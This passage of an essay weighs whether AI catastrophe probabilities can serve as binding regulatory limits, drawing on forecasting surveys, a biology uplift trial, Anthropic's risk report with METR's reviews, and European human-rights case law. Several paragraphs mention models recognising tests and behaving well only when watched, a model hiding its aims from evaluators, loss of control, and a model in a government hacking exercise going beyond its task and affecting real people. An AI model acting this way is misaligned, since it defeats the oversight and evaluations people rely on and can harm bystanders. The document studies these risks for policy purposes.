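The method favours covering many dangers roughly over analysing a few precisely, which suits a field where the worst danger may be one nobody has studied. But if the probabilities of three links are each known only to within a tenfold band, their product can lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. Keeping the highest reasonable estimate is cautious, but it also makes the final figure higher than the team's best guess, so it may exceed a limit that the best guess would meet.

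### How an experiment supplies one link

A controlled experiment can replace a guess about one step towards a catastrophe with a measurement. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, describes a randomised trial that recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted real laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Of these participants, 77 could use AI models and the other 76 had only the internet.

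About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet group, which was not a significant difference. AI may have helped a little with individual steps. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

This is the best kind of evidence for a link in a risk model because it measures what people can do with an AI model, not how well the model answers questions. AI models had done very well on written biology tests, so a forecaster relying on those scores would have expected a larger effect.

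However, only about nine of the 153 people finished the core tasks, too few to estimate AI's effect precisely. The results are consistent with AI having cut the chance of finishing to about a fifth or nearly tripled it. If a regulator allowed a model to do no more than double an attacker's chance of success, as in the example based on Koessler and colleagues' proposal, this trial could not show whether the models met that limit. Reliably detecting a rise from 6% to 12% would take about 350 people in each group.

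The result also applies only to novices who used models from mid-2025. The invented chain above concerns groups that are already capable, and AI might help them more or with different steps. Developers had released better models by the time the researchers published, so someone would have to repeat the trial regularly to keep this one link up to date. No experiment can measure some of the other links, such as how many groups want to carry out an attack.

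### What experts expect

Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from asking people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, with answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Forecasting tournaments have fewer participants, who must explain and revise their answers. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes one held in 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts on particular dangers, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

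| Who | Harm and period | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar permanent loss of power caused by AI, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people can't control AI | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
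| Experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |

The 2% to 12% range that Noetel cites for Australia matches the last two rows, so only its lower end comes from the superforecasters. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' chance of extinction is about 1 in 20,000 a year and the experts' about 1 in 2,600. If the British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year were applied to extinction, AI would be acceptable on the superforecasters' estimate but not on the experts'.

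The researchers' median probability of extinction because people can't control AI was twice their median for extinction caused by AI in general. This is inconsistent, because the first is one form of the second and can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but a gap like this suggests that the wording affected the answers as much as any settled belief did. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted replied, and those who did may have thought more about the danger than the rest.

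Discussion hardly narrows the disagreement. The tournament offered prizes for persuading others, but the two groups stayed far apart. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. After weeks of reading and debate, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The first figure is about 170 times the second, a larger ratio than that between the best estimate and either extreme in the invented chain.

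Nobody can score these forecasts until 2100, but some of the same people made predictions about AI progress that can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, did so in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI models reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Across four such measures of progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

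Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. That is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate of the danger, because people who underestimated AI in 2025 presumably also underestimated what it could do by 2100. It doesn't show that the experts' 3% is right, because someone can predict test scores well and still misjudge how often a capable model leads to deaths. Participants who did better on the short-term questions also didn't hold noticeably different views about extinction.

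Even a perfect record on ordinary questions would be weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities accurately. Distinguishing a forecaster whose 0.4% estimates are accurate from one whose estimates should have been 3% would require the outcomes of a hundred or more comparable events.

Forecasts are more useful when they connect the danger to something measurable. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. With stronger safeguards on AI models and checks on synthetic DNA orders, the estimate would fall to 0.4%.

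This comes close to the method AI risk budgets lack for converting capability into harm, though it rests on judgement. Most participants expected AI to reach that score only after 2030, but an OpenAI model had reached it by April 2025. The laboratory trial that summer then found little benefit for novices. This doesn't contradict the experts, who were judging the danger from everyone, including trained biologists. But the early score and the trial suggest that forecasters can expect capabilities too late and assume too readily that they lead to harm.

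### A company's own estimate and its reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the company's own models and describes likelihoods in words instead of numerical probabilities. One of its main claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer didn't intend, and the misalignment is pervasive if it affects the model's behaviour generally. Another claim is that, if such misalignment exists, Anthropic is somewhat likely to prevent it from causing a catastrophe.

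These claims form a chain without numbers. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 75%, which leaves a 0.25% chance that a model is badly misaligned and Anthropic's protections would fail. Another reader might choose 10% and 55%, which leaves 4.5%, or 18 times as much. (The chance of a catastrophe would be lower in both cases, since the model would also have to attempt something catastrophic and be able to do it.)

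Anthropic gives four arguments that its current models are very unlikely to be misaligned. They draw on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to go wrong, how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. On each argument alone, Anthropic rates misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent, but a model that could hide its aims might undermine several of the arguments at once. Anthropic's report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

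According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in its previous report to "low". It also revised its earlier rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. An assessor who used the filters' estimated success rate to calculate the risk during those months would have underestimated it.

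METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments, including a February report that rated the risk from models automating research and development "very low", partly based on a staff survey. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but not with the argument for it, because the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because later tests, including its own, indicated that the model couldn't do such research by itself.

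Anthropic gave METR much more private data for a review of the same topic in the August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The review that bears most directly on losing control of AI came out in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claims about misalignment. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

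The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

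The reviewers were therefore reassured mostly by the low probability they gave to a misaligned model being able to cause a catastrophe. The rapid growth of METR's time horizons suggests that this probability is rising.

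## Whether uncertain estimates can serve as a limit

Suppose a state forbids the release of any AI model that adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills more than a million people. A developer's best estimate for its new model is 1 in 100,000, but its assessors can say with 95% confidence only that the chance is below 1 in 50 (their credible upper bound). The best estimate is a tenth of the limit, and the upper bound is 200 times the limit. At a million deaths per catastrophe, the limit allows an average of 100 deaths a year, the best estimate implies 10, and the upper bound implies 20,000.

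Experts' published estimates already differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so a range like this is not far-fetched. Sceptics think such figures can't support a binding limit. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A probability can guide policy only if it rests on past frequencies, a sound model or the forecaster's proven record.
2. Estimates of AI catastrophe rest on none of these.
3. What assessors measure reacts to them and to events, because people adapt and models may recognise tests.
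4. The companies that produce the estimates gain from low ones.
5. A numerical limit therefore gives false assurance and should not bind anyone.

### What a probability has to rest on

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, make the fullest case for the sceptics in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments using such forecasts to justify restricting people, though they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability and think forecasts may help companies make decisions.

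Narayanan and Kapoor think a probability is only a guess unless it rests on past frequencies, a model or, failing those, the forecaster's good record on similar questions. They think a government owes people a better reason than a guess for limiting their freedom. A car insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests.

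The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied that their standard of justification would invalidate much of existing law, since governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetically modified crops with only rough estimates of the risks. He is right about that, and his argument shows that a state may act without a good estimate of the probability. But it doesn't follow that a bad estimate can serve as a limit.

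A rough probability is enough for some decisions, though. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Analysts can't say where in that range the benefits will fall, but they don't need to, because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty, meaning that people know the range but not the probabilities within it. Similarly, if the whole range of risk estimates for an AI model lay above or below a limit of 1 in 10,000, it would be clear whether the model met the limit, even without a reliable best estimate. The sceptics' objection is strongest when the range straddles the limit, as it does for the imaginary developer.

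### Whether AI has any such basis

People have looked for precedents for human extinction by AI in animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They also doubt that good forecasting records would help. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one reports it exactly and the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under a common scoring rule, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for a 95% chance that the exact forecaster scores better, because the two differ on only about one forecast in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. This is a serious problem for a limit of 1 in 10,000, which is far below the level at which scoring can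 readily detect such errors.

Tokson thinks it helps to split the question into steps. AI would have to become more capable than people, fail to share their aims, and then displace them. Each step has a precedent. Machines already beat people at chess and Go, AI systems have pursued aims their designers didn't intend, and since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have been dying out 100 to 1,000 times faster than before. He would estimate the probability of each step and multiply. His precedents are good evidence that the danger isn't zero, but they don't give a frequency for any step, so a regulator can't use them to tell whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

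The sceptics' case is weaker for harms that people have caused before. According to Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cyber intrusions are common enough to yield statistics. Analysts can also extrapolate from past terrorist attacks. By contrast, titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that too few people have died because of AI to show a trend. Even a clear trend would describe today's AI rather than the future systems that people fear.

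Narayanan and Kapoor have always accepted forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects. In November 2026 they founded a research organisation with a colleague. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they expect AI to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, and plan regular tests of whether it can, for early warning. They expect AI's effects to come only as fast as people and organisations change, and they want policy to centre on resilience. They are much less dismissive of powerful AI than many sceptics, but their approach still relies on measuring capabilities and doesn't put a probability on disaster.

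### Measurements that provoke a reaction

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay argued that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless because AI has no baseline like the one for CO2, where analysts can calculate what would happen if nobody cut emissions. The reader noted that AI risk exists only because of what people do, and that people respond to it. An asteroid, by contrast, doesn't change course when astronomers estimate its path. Even apart from concerns about catastrophe, companies try to make their AI systems controllable because customers want products that do what they ask.

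Assessors can state the conditions behind an estimate, such as the chance of a catastrophe if a developer releases a particular model with particular safeguards and nobody adds others. Dutch engineers do something similar when they include the share of people who would evacuate in their calculations for dikes. An estimate of this kind no longer holds when the conditions change, for example when attackers find a way round a safeguard.

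Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, treats a company's safety level as a measurement of its catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe directly. Such a measurement needs reliability, meaning that repeated assessments agree, and validity, meaning that it reflects what it is supposed to measure. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would produce highly reliable results with no validity.

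A model may behave well in a test only because it knows it is being tested. A regulator can allow for this by raising the risk estimate when a model misbehaves, but lowering it for good behaviour only as far as the developer can show that the model didn't know about the test. This avoids false reassurance, but a developer may then have no way to prove that a safe model is safe.

### Who gains from a low estimate

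AI companies have reasons to be optimistic about risk, as did NASA's managers, who put the risk of losing a Space Shuttle a thousand times lower than some engineers did. A binding limit would strengthen those reasons. Companies can also influence the definitions. Kasirzadeh warns that a company might argue for a higher death toll in the definition of a catastrophe so that its system falls into a lower risk class. She suggests tying companies' financial obligations to how accurately they classify their models, and setting up oversight panels with experts from several fields.

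Outside forecasters may instead overestimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, and that scoring rules penalize forecasters far more for calling a disaster impossible than for exaggerating its chance. They chose not to look for biases towards low estimates because they think people who want restrictions must justify their own figures. Their analysis therefore leaves out the developer, who would supply the estimate under a risk limit and has the most obvious interest in a low one.

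Dropping numerical estimates wouldn't remove the bias. A company that wants to release a model can call the danger "very unlikely" as easily as it can put it at 1 in 100,000, and outsiders will find the phrase harder to dispute. Because NASA's managers and engineers had both given figures, Richard Feynman could show that they disagreed. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities also makes people more accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well.

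Narayanan and Kapoor think experts usually turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the word for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. A probability published alone does invite such loose interpretation. If forecasters publish their chain of assumptions with a figure for each, critics can dispute specific steps, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want forecasters to publish their reasoning and evidence.

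### Releasing a model is also a decision

Defenders of limits often reply that every release already accepts some probability of disaster. Suppose a new model would bring £2 billion of benefits, and a catastrophe would kill a million people. At £2 million per death, the figure used in the earlier example of a reactor's cooling system, the catastrophe would cost £2 trillion. The release is worthwhile only if it adds less than 1 in 1,000 to the chance of the catastrophe. Whoever approves it acts as if that were true, whether or not anyone has written down a number.

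Economists such as Milton Friedman argued that people can be treated as having a probability for every event, since their choices reveal one. Sunstein answers that an observer could also calculate probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean the dogs know the risks. He is right. A company's decision similarly shows what it is willing to bet, which may have little to do with the actual danger.

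But the calculation makes the question easier, because a regulator can ask whether anyone can show that the probability of a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000, rather than ask for the probability itself. If no one will answer, either the company or the state still makes the choice.

### Limits on the upper bound

A state can also require the credible upper bound, and not only the best estimate, to be below the limit. The regulator would have to specify the confidence level, because assessors who need to be only 80% confident will produce a lower upper bound than those who need to be 95% confident.

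Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers a way to express what such a rule would measure. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1 in 3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief in a star is 1 in 6. Up to four sides could have one, so what he calls its Plausibility is 4 in 6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from ignorance about the three hidden sides.

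The same method can describe the imaginary developer. Suppose its assessors are 0.001% certain of a catastrophe, 98% certain that there will be none, and ignorant about the remaining 2%. Lohn's formula leaves out the ignorance and gives a probability of about 1 in 100,000, while the Plausibility is 1 in 50. The best estimate is low because it omits what the assessors don't know, and a limit on Plausibility would take that ignorance into account. Lohn warns that Plausibility isn't always an upper bound on probability, and that his measures are also attempts "to quantify the unknowable". They still involve guesswork, but they show how much of it an estimate contains.

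Regulating the upper bound of a risk estimate gives developers a reason to reduce their uncertainty about the risk. After a year of good research, a best estimate of 1 in 100,000 may stay the same, while the upper bound should fall. If the bound came only from tests, a developer would need 30,000 trials without a failure to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, compared with 150 for a bound of 1 in 50. But if nobody knows how to test for a danger, the upper bound may never fall below a strict limit, in which case the limit works as a ban.

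### Who has to prove what

When the range of a risk estimate includes the limit, the outcome depends on who has to resolve the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor place that burden on people who want restrictions. Kasirzadeh applies the precautionary principle and would place it on developers at the higher safety levels. Those developers would have to test for longer and in more varied conditions, assume a wider safety margin, and release a model in stages, starting in tightly controlled settings.

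In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they fear the second approach. They cite the example of encryption software, which American officials once treated as a weapon for export purposes, criminally investigating a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. For AI, they expect restrictions to gain only a few months before rivals catch up, while the state's power over research and publication keeps growing. The more an intervention acts before harm occurs, burdens people who aren't responsible for it, or bypasses normal lawmaking, the more justification they would demand. A risk limit passed by a parliament would raise the first two concerns but not the third.

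The case for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it has the model and the money to test it, and can gather evidence that nobody else can. Wrongly delaying a safe model is also a less serious mistake than approving a dangerous one, because a regulator can approve the safe model later but nobody can reverse a catastrophe. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers already have to satisfy a regulator before a plant can operate or an aircraft can enter service.

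Uncertainty also affects the sceptics' own conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Another reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. No past frequencies, tested model or forecasting record supports their claim either. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Switzerland's argument that there was no established method for setting a national carbon budget, but in that case scientists could at least estimate the world's remaining total.

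Placing the burden on developers has a weakness. Nobody can prove that a new technology will never cause a disaster, so a rule that counted every conceivable danger would block every new technology. A workable rule therefore needs a test for which dangers developers must address.

### Precaution without a probability

Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear*, proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. For these risks, regulators might do best to follow the maximin rule, which requires no probabilities and means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

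The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein discusses, illustrates the rule with a choice between two offers. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, most people would take the second. Gardiner requires the threat to be credible, which would exclude an alien invasion. He also requires, following the philosopher John Rawls, that people care little about what they give up. AI fits this condition badly. Sunstein wrote in 2024 that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety.

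Strict maximin also ignores everything except the worst case. A society that faced a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability could spend everything on preventing the first few and have nothing left to address a 90% chance of a serious but lesser harm. The rule also cannot rank options whose worst cases are equally bad, as when a state that holds back its own developers is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by a foreign one. Tokson recommends maximin for AI but uses it to support basic safety requirements like those in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A rule based only on the worst case would support a ban more readily than basic requirements, so his argument must also rely on other considerations.

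Sunstein's later version is more moderate. He asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people would lose by avoiding it. A regulator can often answer both roughly without any probability. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable if the possible catastrophe is genuine and waiting is imprudent, even if the measures turn out to be excessive. This gives a regulator good reason to act, but no standard for when a developer has done enough. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) also argue that international law requires states to act on the threat of extinction by AI without knowing its probability.

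### Defences that need no estimate

Governments can avoid much of the dispute by building resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for security testing of hospitals, schools and power grids, and to reward people who report software flaws. They also propose making biological attacks harder by screening orders for synthetic biology products, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to get past the controls. Most of these measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI, so a government can justify them even if it thinks the risk from AI is negligible.

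They point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and have been freely available, and that defenders made good use of them. But they admit that the change was painful, and that American governments have been poor at the ordinary policymaking that resilience needs. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than the risks can be guarded against.

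*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) gives a further reason to prepare for failure: regulation based on risk management can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee. A limit on estimated risk can't prevent them either.

However, resilience doesn't replace a limit. A government still has to decide how much to spend on it, and a budget based on a negligible risk will be too small if the risk is 1 in 50. Defences against hackers and epidemics would also do much less against an AI system that could overpower the governments running them.

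### Deciding the example

The table shows how each position would treat the imaginary developer, whose best estimate is 1 in 100,000 and whose upper bound is 1 in 50.

| Position | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the best estimate | Release | 1 in 100,000 is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Limit on the average over the range | Hold | The average is at least 1 in 1,000 |
| Limit on the upper bound, with the burden on the developer | Hold | The bound must first fall 200-fold |
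| Narayanan and Kapoor | Release, and strengthen society's defences | Neither figure justifies a restriction |
| Precaution without a number | Depends on the cost of waiting | Hold if existing models offer nearly the same benefits |

If the assessors are 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 50, they allow a 5% chance that it is 1 in 50 or higher. That possibility alone adds at least 1 in 1,000 (5% of 1 in 50), or ten times the limit, to their average estimate. For the average to meet the limit, they would have to be more than 99.5% confident that the chance is below 1 in 50.

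In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates objects to relying on averages when estimates span several orders of magnitude, because an average can hide that most of the possibilities are much less dangerous. He prefers to show the whole distribution. That better describes what assessors think, but a regulator who wants to limit expected deaths has to include the bad possibilities, since most of the expected deaths come from them. A limit on the best estimate alone would therefore give the false assurance that sceptics predict.

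### Misuse and loss of control

If the hypothetical catastrophe is a biological attack, the developer can work on narrowing the estimate while it holds the model back. Perhaps the upper bound is high because assessors don't know whether novices can follow the model's instructions or how often suppliers would refuse a suspicious order. A trial could reduce the first uncertainty, and test orders could reduce the second. If each study cut the upper bound fourteenfold, it would come very close to the limit. Ziosi and colleagues note that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. But some past frequencies are available here, and more work can fill some of the gaps. A binding limit on the upper bound is a reasonable goal for attacks by known kinds of people using known methods, and hacking is the easiest place to start.

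Loss of control is different, because assessors have no earlier cases to count and can't rely on tests. For this harm, the sceptics are right about almost everything, but wrong that a limit should not be binding. A limit on the upper bound of the estimated risk wouldn't give false assurance, because at present a developer could meet it only by keeping its model too weak, or too restricted, to cause a catastrophe. Governments that wanted more capable AI than the limit allowed would be tempted to accept developers' best estimates instead of upper bounds.

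## Whether human rights law could require numbers for AI

A government that finds a strict limit on AI risk inconvenient can simply decline to set one, unless the law obliges it to. In Europe the climate judgment is the most promising source of such an obligation, but it concerned greenhouse gases, and no court appears to have extended it to AI. An applicant who wanted to extend it would have to establish five things:

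1. The European Convention on Human Rights protects people from a catastrophe that may never happen.
2. It therefore obliges states to regulate the private companies that develop frontier AI.
3. This regulation can't be effective unless the state puts a number on what it allows.
4. An agreed goal and agreed science exist, from which a state can derive the number.
5. A maximum probability, a compute threshold or a capability limit is the right sort of number.

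Suppose an association brings such a case because it fears an AI-assisted attack or a loss of control over AI that kills more than a million people. Suppose too that the Court again rejects the defence that one state's action changes nothing, and that it lets the association sue, although the European Court of Human Rights turned associations away by 6 votes to 1 in a 2025 pollution case.

### The neighbours of two Swiss nuclear plants

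The least helpful precedents for the association concern nuclear power. In December 1992 the Swiss government extended the operating licence of the Mühleberg plant and allowed it to produce 10% more power. Residents within five kilometres had asked for its closure because they believed it had construction defects that nobody could repair. Swiss law gave them no appeal to a court, so ten of them brought a case in Strasbourg under Article 6, the right to have a court decide disputes about one's civil rights.

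In *Case of Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the applicants' claim by 12 votes to 8. The majority found no proof that the applicants personally faced a danger that was serious, specific and, "above all, imminent". Without such proof, the Court thought the link between the licence and their physical safety was too remote for Article 6 to apply.

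Neighbours of another Swiss plant, Beznau II, tried again with a new report by a German institute, which listed weaknesses in the plant's emergency cooling, fire protection and power supply. They lost by 12 votes to 5 in *Case of Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000). The Court thought their real objection was to nuclear power itself, and held that how best to regulate it was a policy decision for each state's democratic process. The Swiss government had also relied on a probabilistic safety analysis indicating that an accident was unlikely, so the state had already done for this plant much of what the association would want it to do for AI.

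The association would fail this test, because nobody can show that a particular AI model puts them personally in imminent danger. Its lawyers would reply that both cases were about Article 6, which concerns whether a domestic dispute directly decides the applicant's own civil rights. That is a narrower question than whether the state must protect people from a danger. The reply is good but incomplete, because the Court added in the Beznau case that the same remoteness left the neighbours with no arguable claim that the licensing decision breached their right to life or their Article 8 rights. In 2024 it cited both nuclear cases and said that climate change gave it no reason to revise its case law on Article 6.

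Five dissenting judges wrote in 2000 that it is virtually impossible to prove imminent danger from an inherently dangerous installation, since nobody had foreseen the catastrophes that had happened elsewhere. This difficulty is greater for AI. In the Mühleberg case, Judge Pettiti, writing a dissent for seven judges, asked whether people have to be irradiated before they can go to court. He quoted the applicants' point that the authorities had already given iodine tablets to households near the plant, which suggested that the state took the risk of an accident seriously.

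### Harm that is late and harm that is unlikely

In paragraph 614 of its climate judgment, *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, the European Court of Human Rights relaxed the requirement of imminence to cover future harms that are "real and highly probable (or virtually certain)" unless the state acts. This helps people who face a distant but almost certain harm. An AI catastrophe is nearly the reverse, because it could happen soon but probably won't happen in any given year.

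The Court has never said how probable a danger must be, and in the climate case it doubted that anyone could devise a general rule. Forecasts would not settle the matter, because in the 2022 tournament the experts put the yearly chance of human extinction by AI above the American benchmark for reactor core damage, while the superforecasters put it below. A court that wanted firm evidence would probably not choose between the two groups.

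A better precedent for the association is *Hardy and Maile v. the United Kingdom* (2012). Two residents of Milford Haven in Wales complained about the risk of an accident at new liquefied natural gas terminals. No accident had happened, but the Court held that Article 8 applied because the terminals could expose people nearby to dangerous effects. It found no violation, since Britain had regulated the terminals and studied the hazards. So Article 8 can cover an industrial disaster that will probably never happen, at least for people who live near the site. The right to life in Article 2 is harder to invoke because it requires a "real and imminent" risk to life.

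### Known hazards and uncertain science

The European Court of Human Rights has become willing to act on incomplete science where a hazard already exists. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum beside it. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. In *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the Grand Chamber held that Turkey had violated the right to life. According to e-lawresources' summary for law students, *Oneryildiz v Turkey*, the state's primary duty is to set up laws and an administration that deter threats to life, including for any industrial activity that is dangerous by nature.

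*Tătar v. Romania* (2009) concerned a spill of water containing cyanide from a gold mine. A father couldn't prove that the spill had worsened his son's asthma, but the Court still found a violation of Article 8 because Romania had not properly assessed the mine's risks or told people about them. The Court relied on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse a state from taking effective and proportionate measures.

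*Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) went further. According to the blog Strasbourg Observers, it was the first pollution case in which the Court found a violation of the right to life. For decades people, many of them in organised crime, had dumped, buried and burned waste on private land in a part of Campania known as the Terra dei Fuochi (land of fires). The Court accepted that there was a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life, and rejected Italy's argument that the applicants had to link the waste to specific illnesses. *In the Land of Fires Italy has violated the right to life*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, reports that the Court cited the precautionary principle and treated the risk as imminent for everyone living in 90 municipalities.

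Italy's knowledge of the problem counted heavily against it. According to ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025), the authorities had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s and the burning since at least 2004, and had seen figures for rising cancer and mortality.

In all three cases, however, the hazard physically existed. Methane had built up, cyanide had escaped and waste was burning. The scientific doubt in the Romanian and Italian cases was about how much the pollution had harmed particular people. For loss of control of AI, the doubt is whether any existing model could cause the harm. These precedents fit AI-assisted hacking best, because attacks already happen and governments can count some of them. They fit biological attacks less well, and loss of control least.

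Government testing could make it harder for a government to claim later that it was unaware of the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute examines frontier models, and in its 2026 hacking exercise a model went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations. Refusing to test wouldn't protect a government either, because the Court also asks what the authorities ought to have known.

### Private developers, at home and abroad

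States must protect people from sufficiently serious dangers even when a private company creates them. They must have rules on licensing, operating, securing and supervising dangerous activities, and must require everyone involved to take practical steps to protect people. The Italian case extends this duty to harm done by criminals, which matters for AI because many of the feared catastrophes begin with someone misusing a model. Moving from a duty to protect people to a duty to regulate AI developers is probably the easiest step in the argument.

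Druzin and colleagues instead argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers disagree about what the principle requires. An applicant to the European Court of Human Rights could avoid much of that dispute, since the Court has used the principle in pollution cases.

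Precaution is an awkward basis for a duty to set numerical risk targets. Druzin and colleagues argue that states must act despite the lack of scientific consensus on the probability of extinction. A state could accept this and respond with licences, compulsory tests and a power to stop a dangerous model, without estimating any probability.

The duty would also reach only some developers. The Convention binds only European states, and the strongest models come mostly from American and Chinese companies. Even within Europe, people can usually sue only the state where they live. *Climate Protection before the European Court of Human Rights* (Winter, 2024) examines the case of six young Portuguese people who sued Portugal and 32 other states over climate change. The Court held that a country's emissions do not place people harmed in other countries under that country's jurisdiction. The applicants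 could therefore complain only about Portugal, where they had not yet gone to court.

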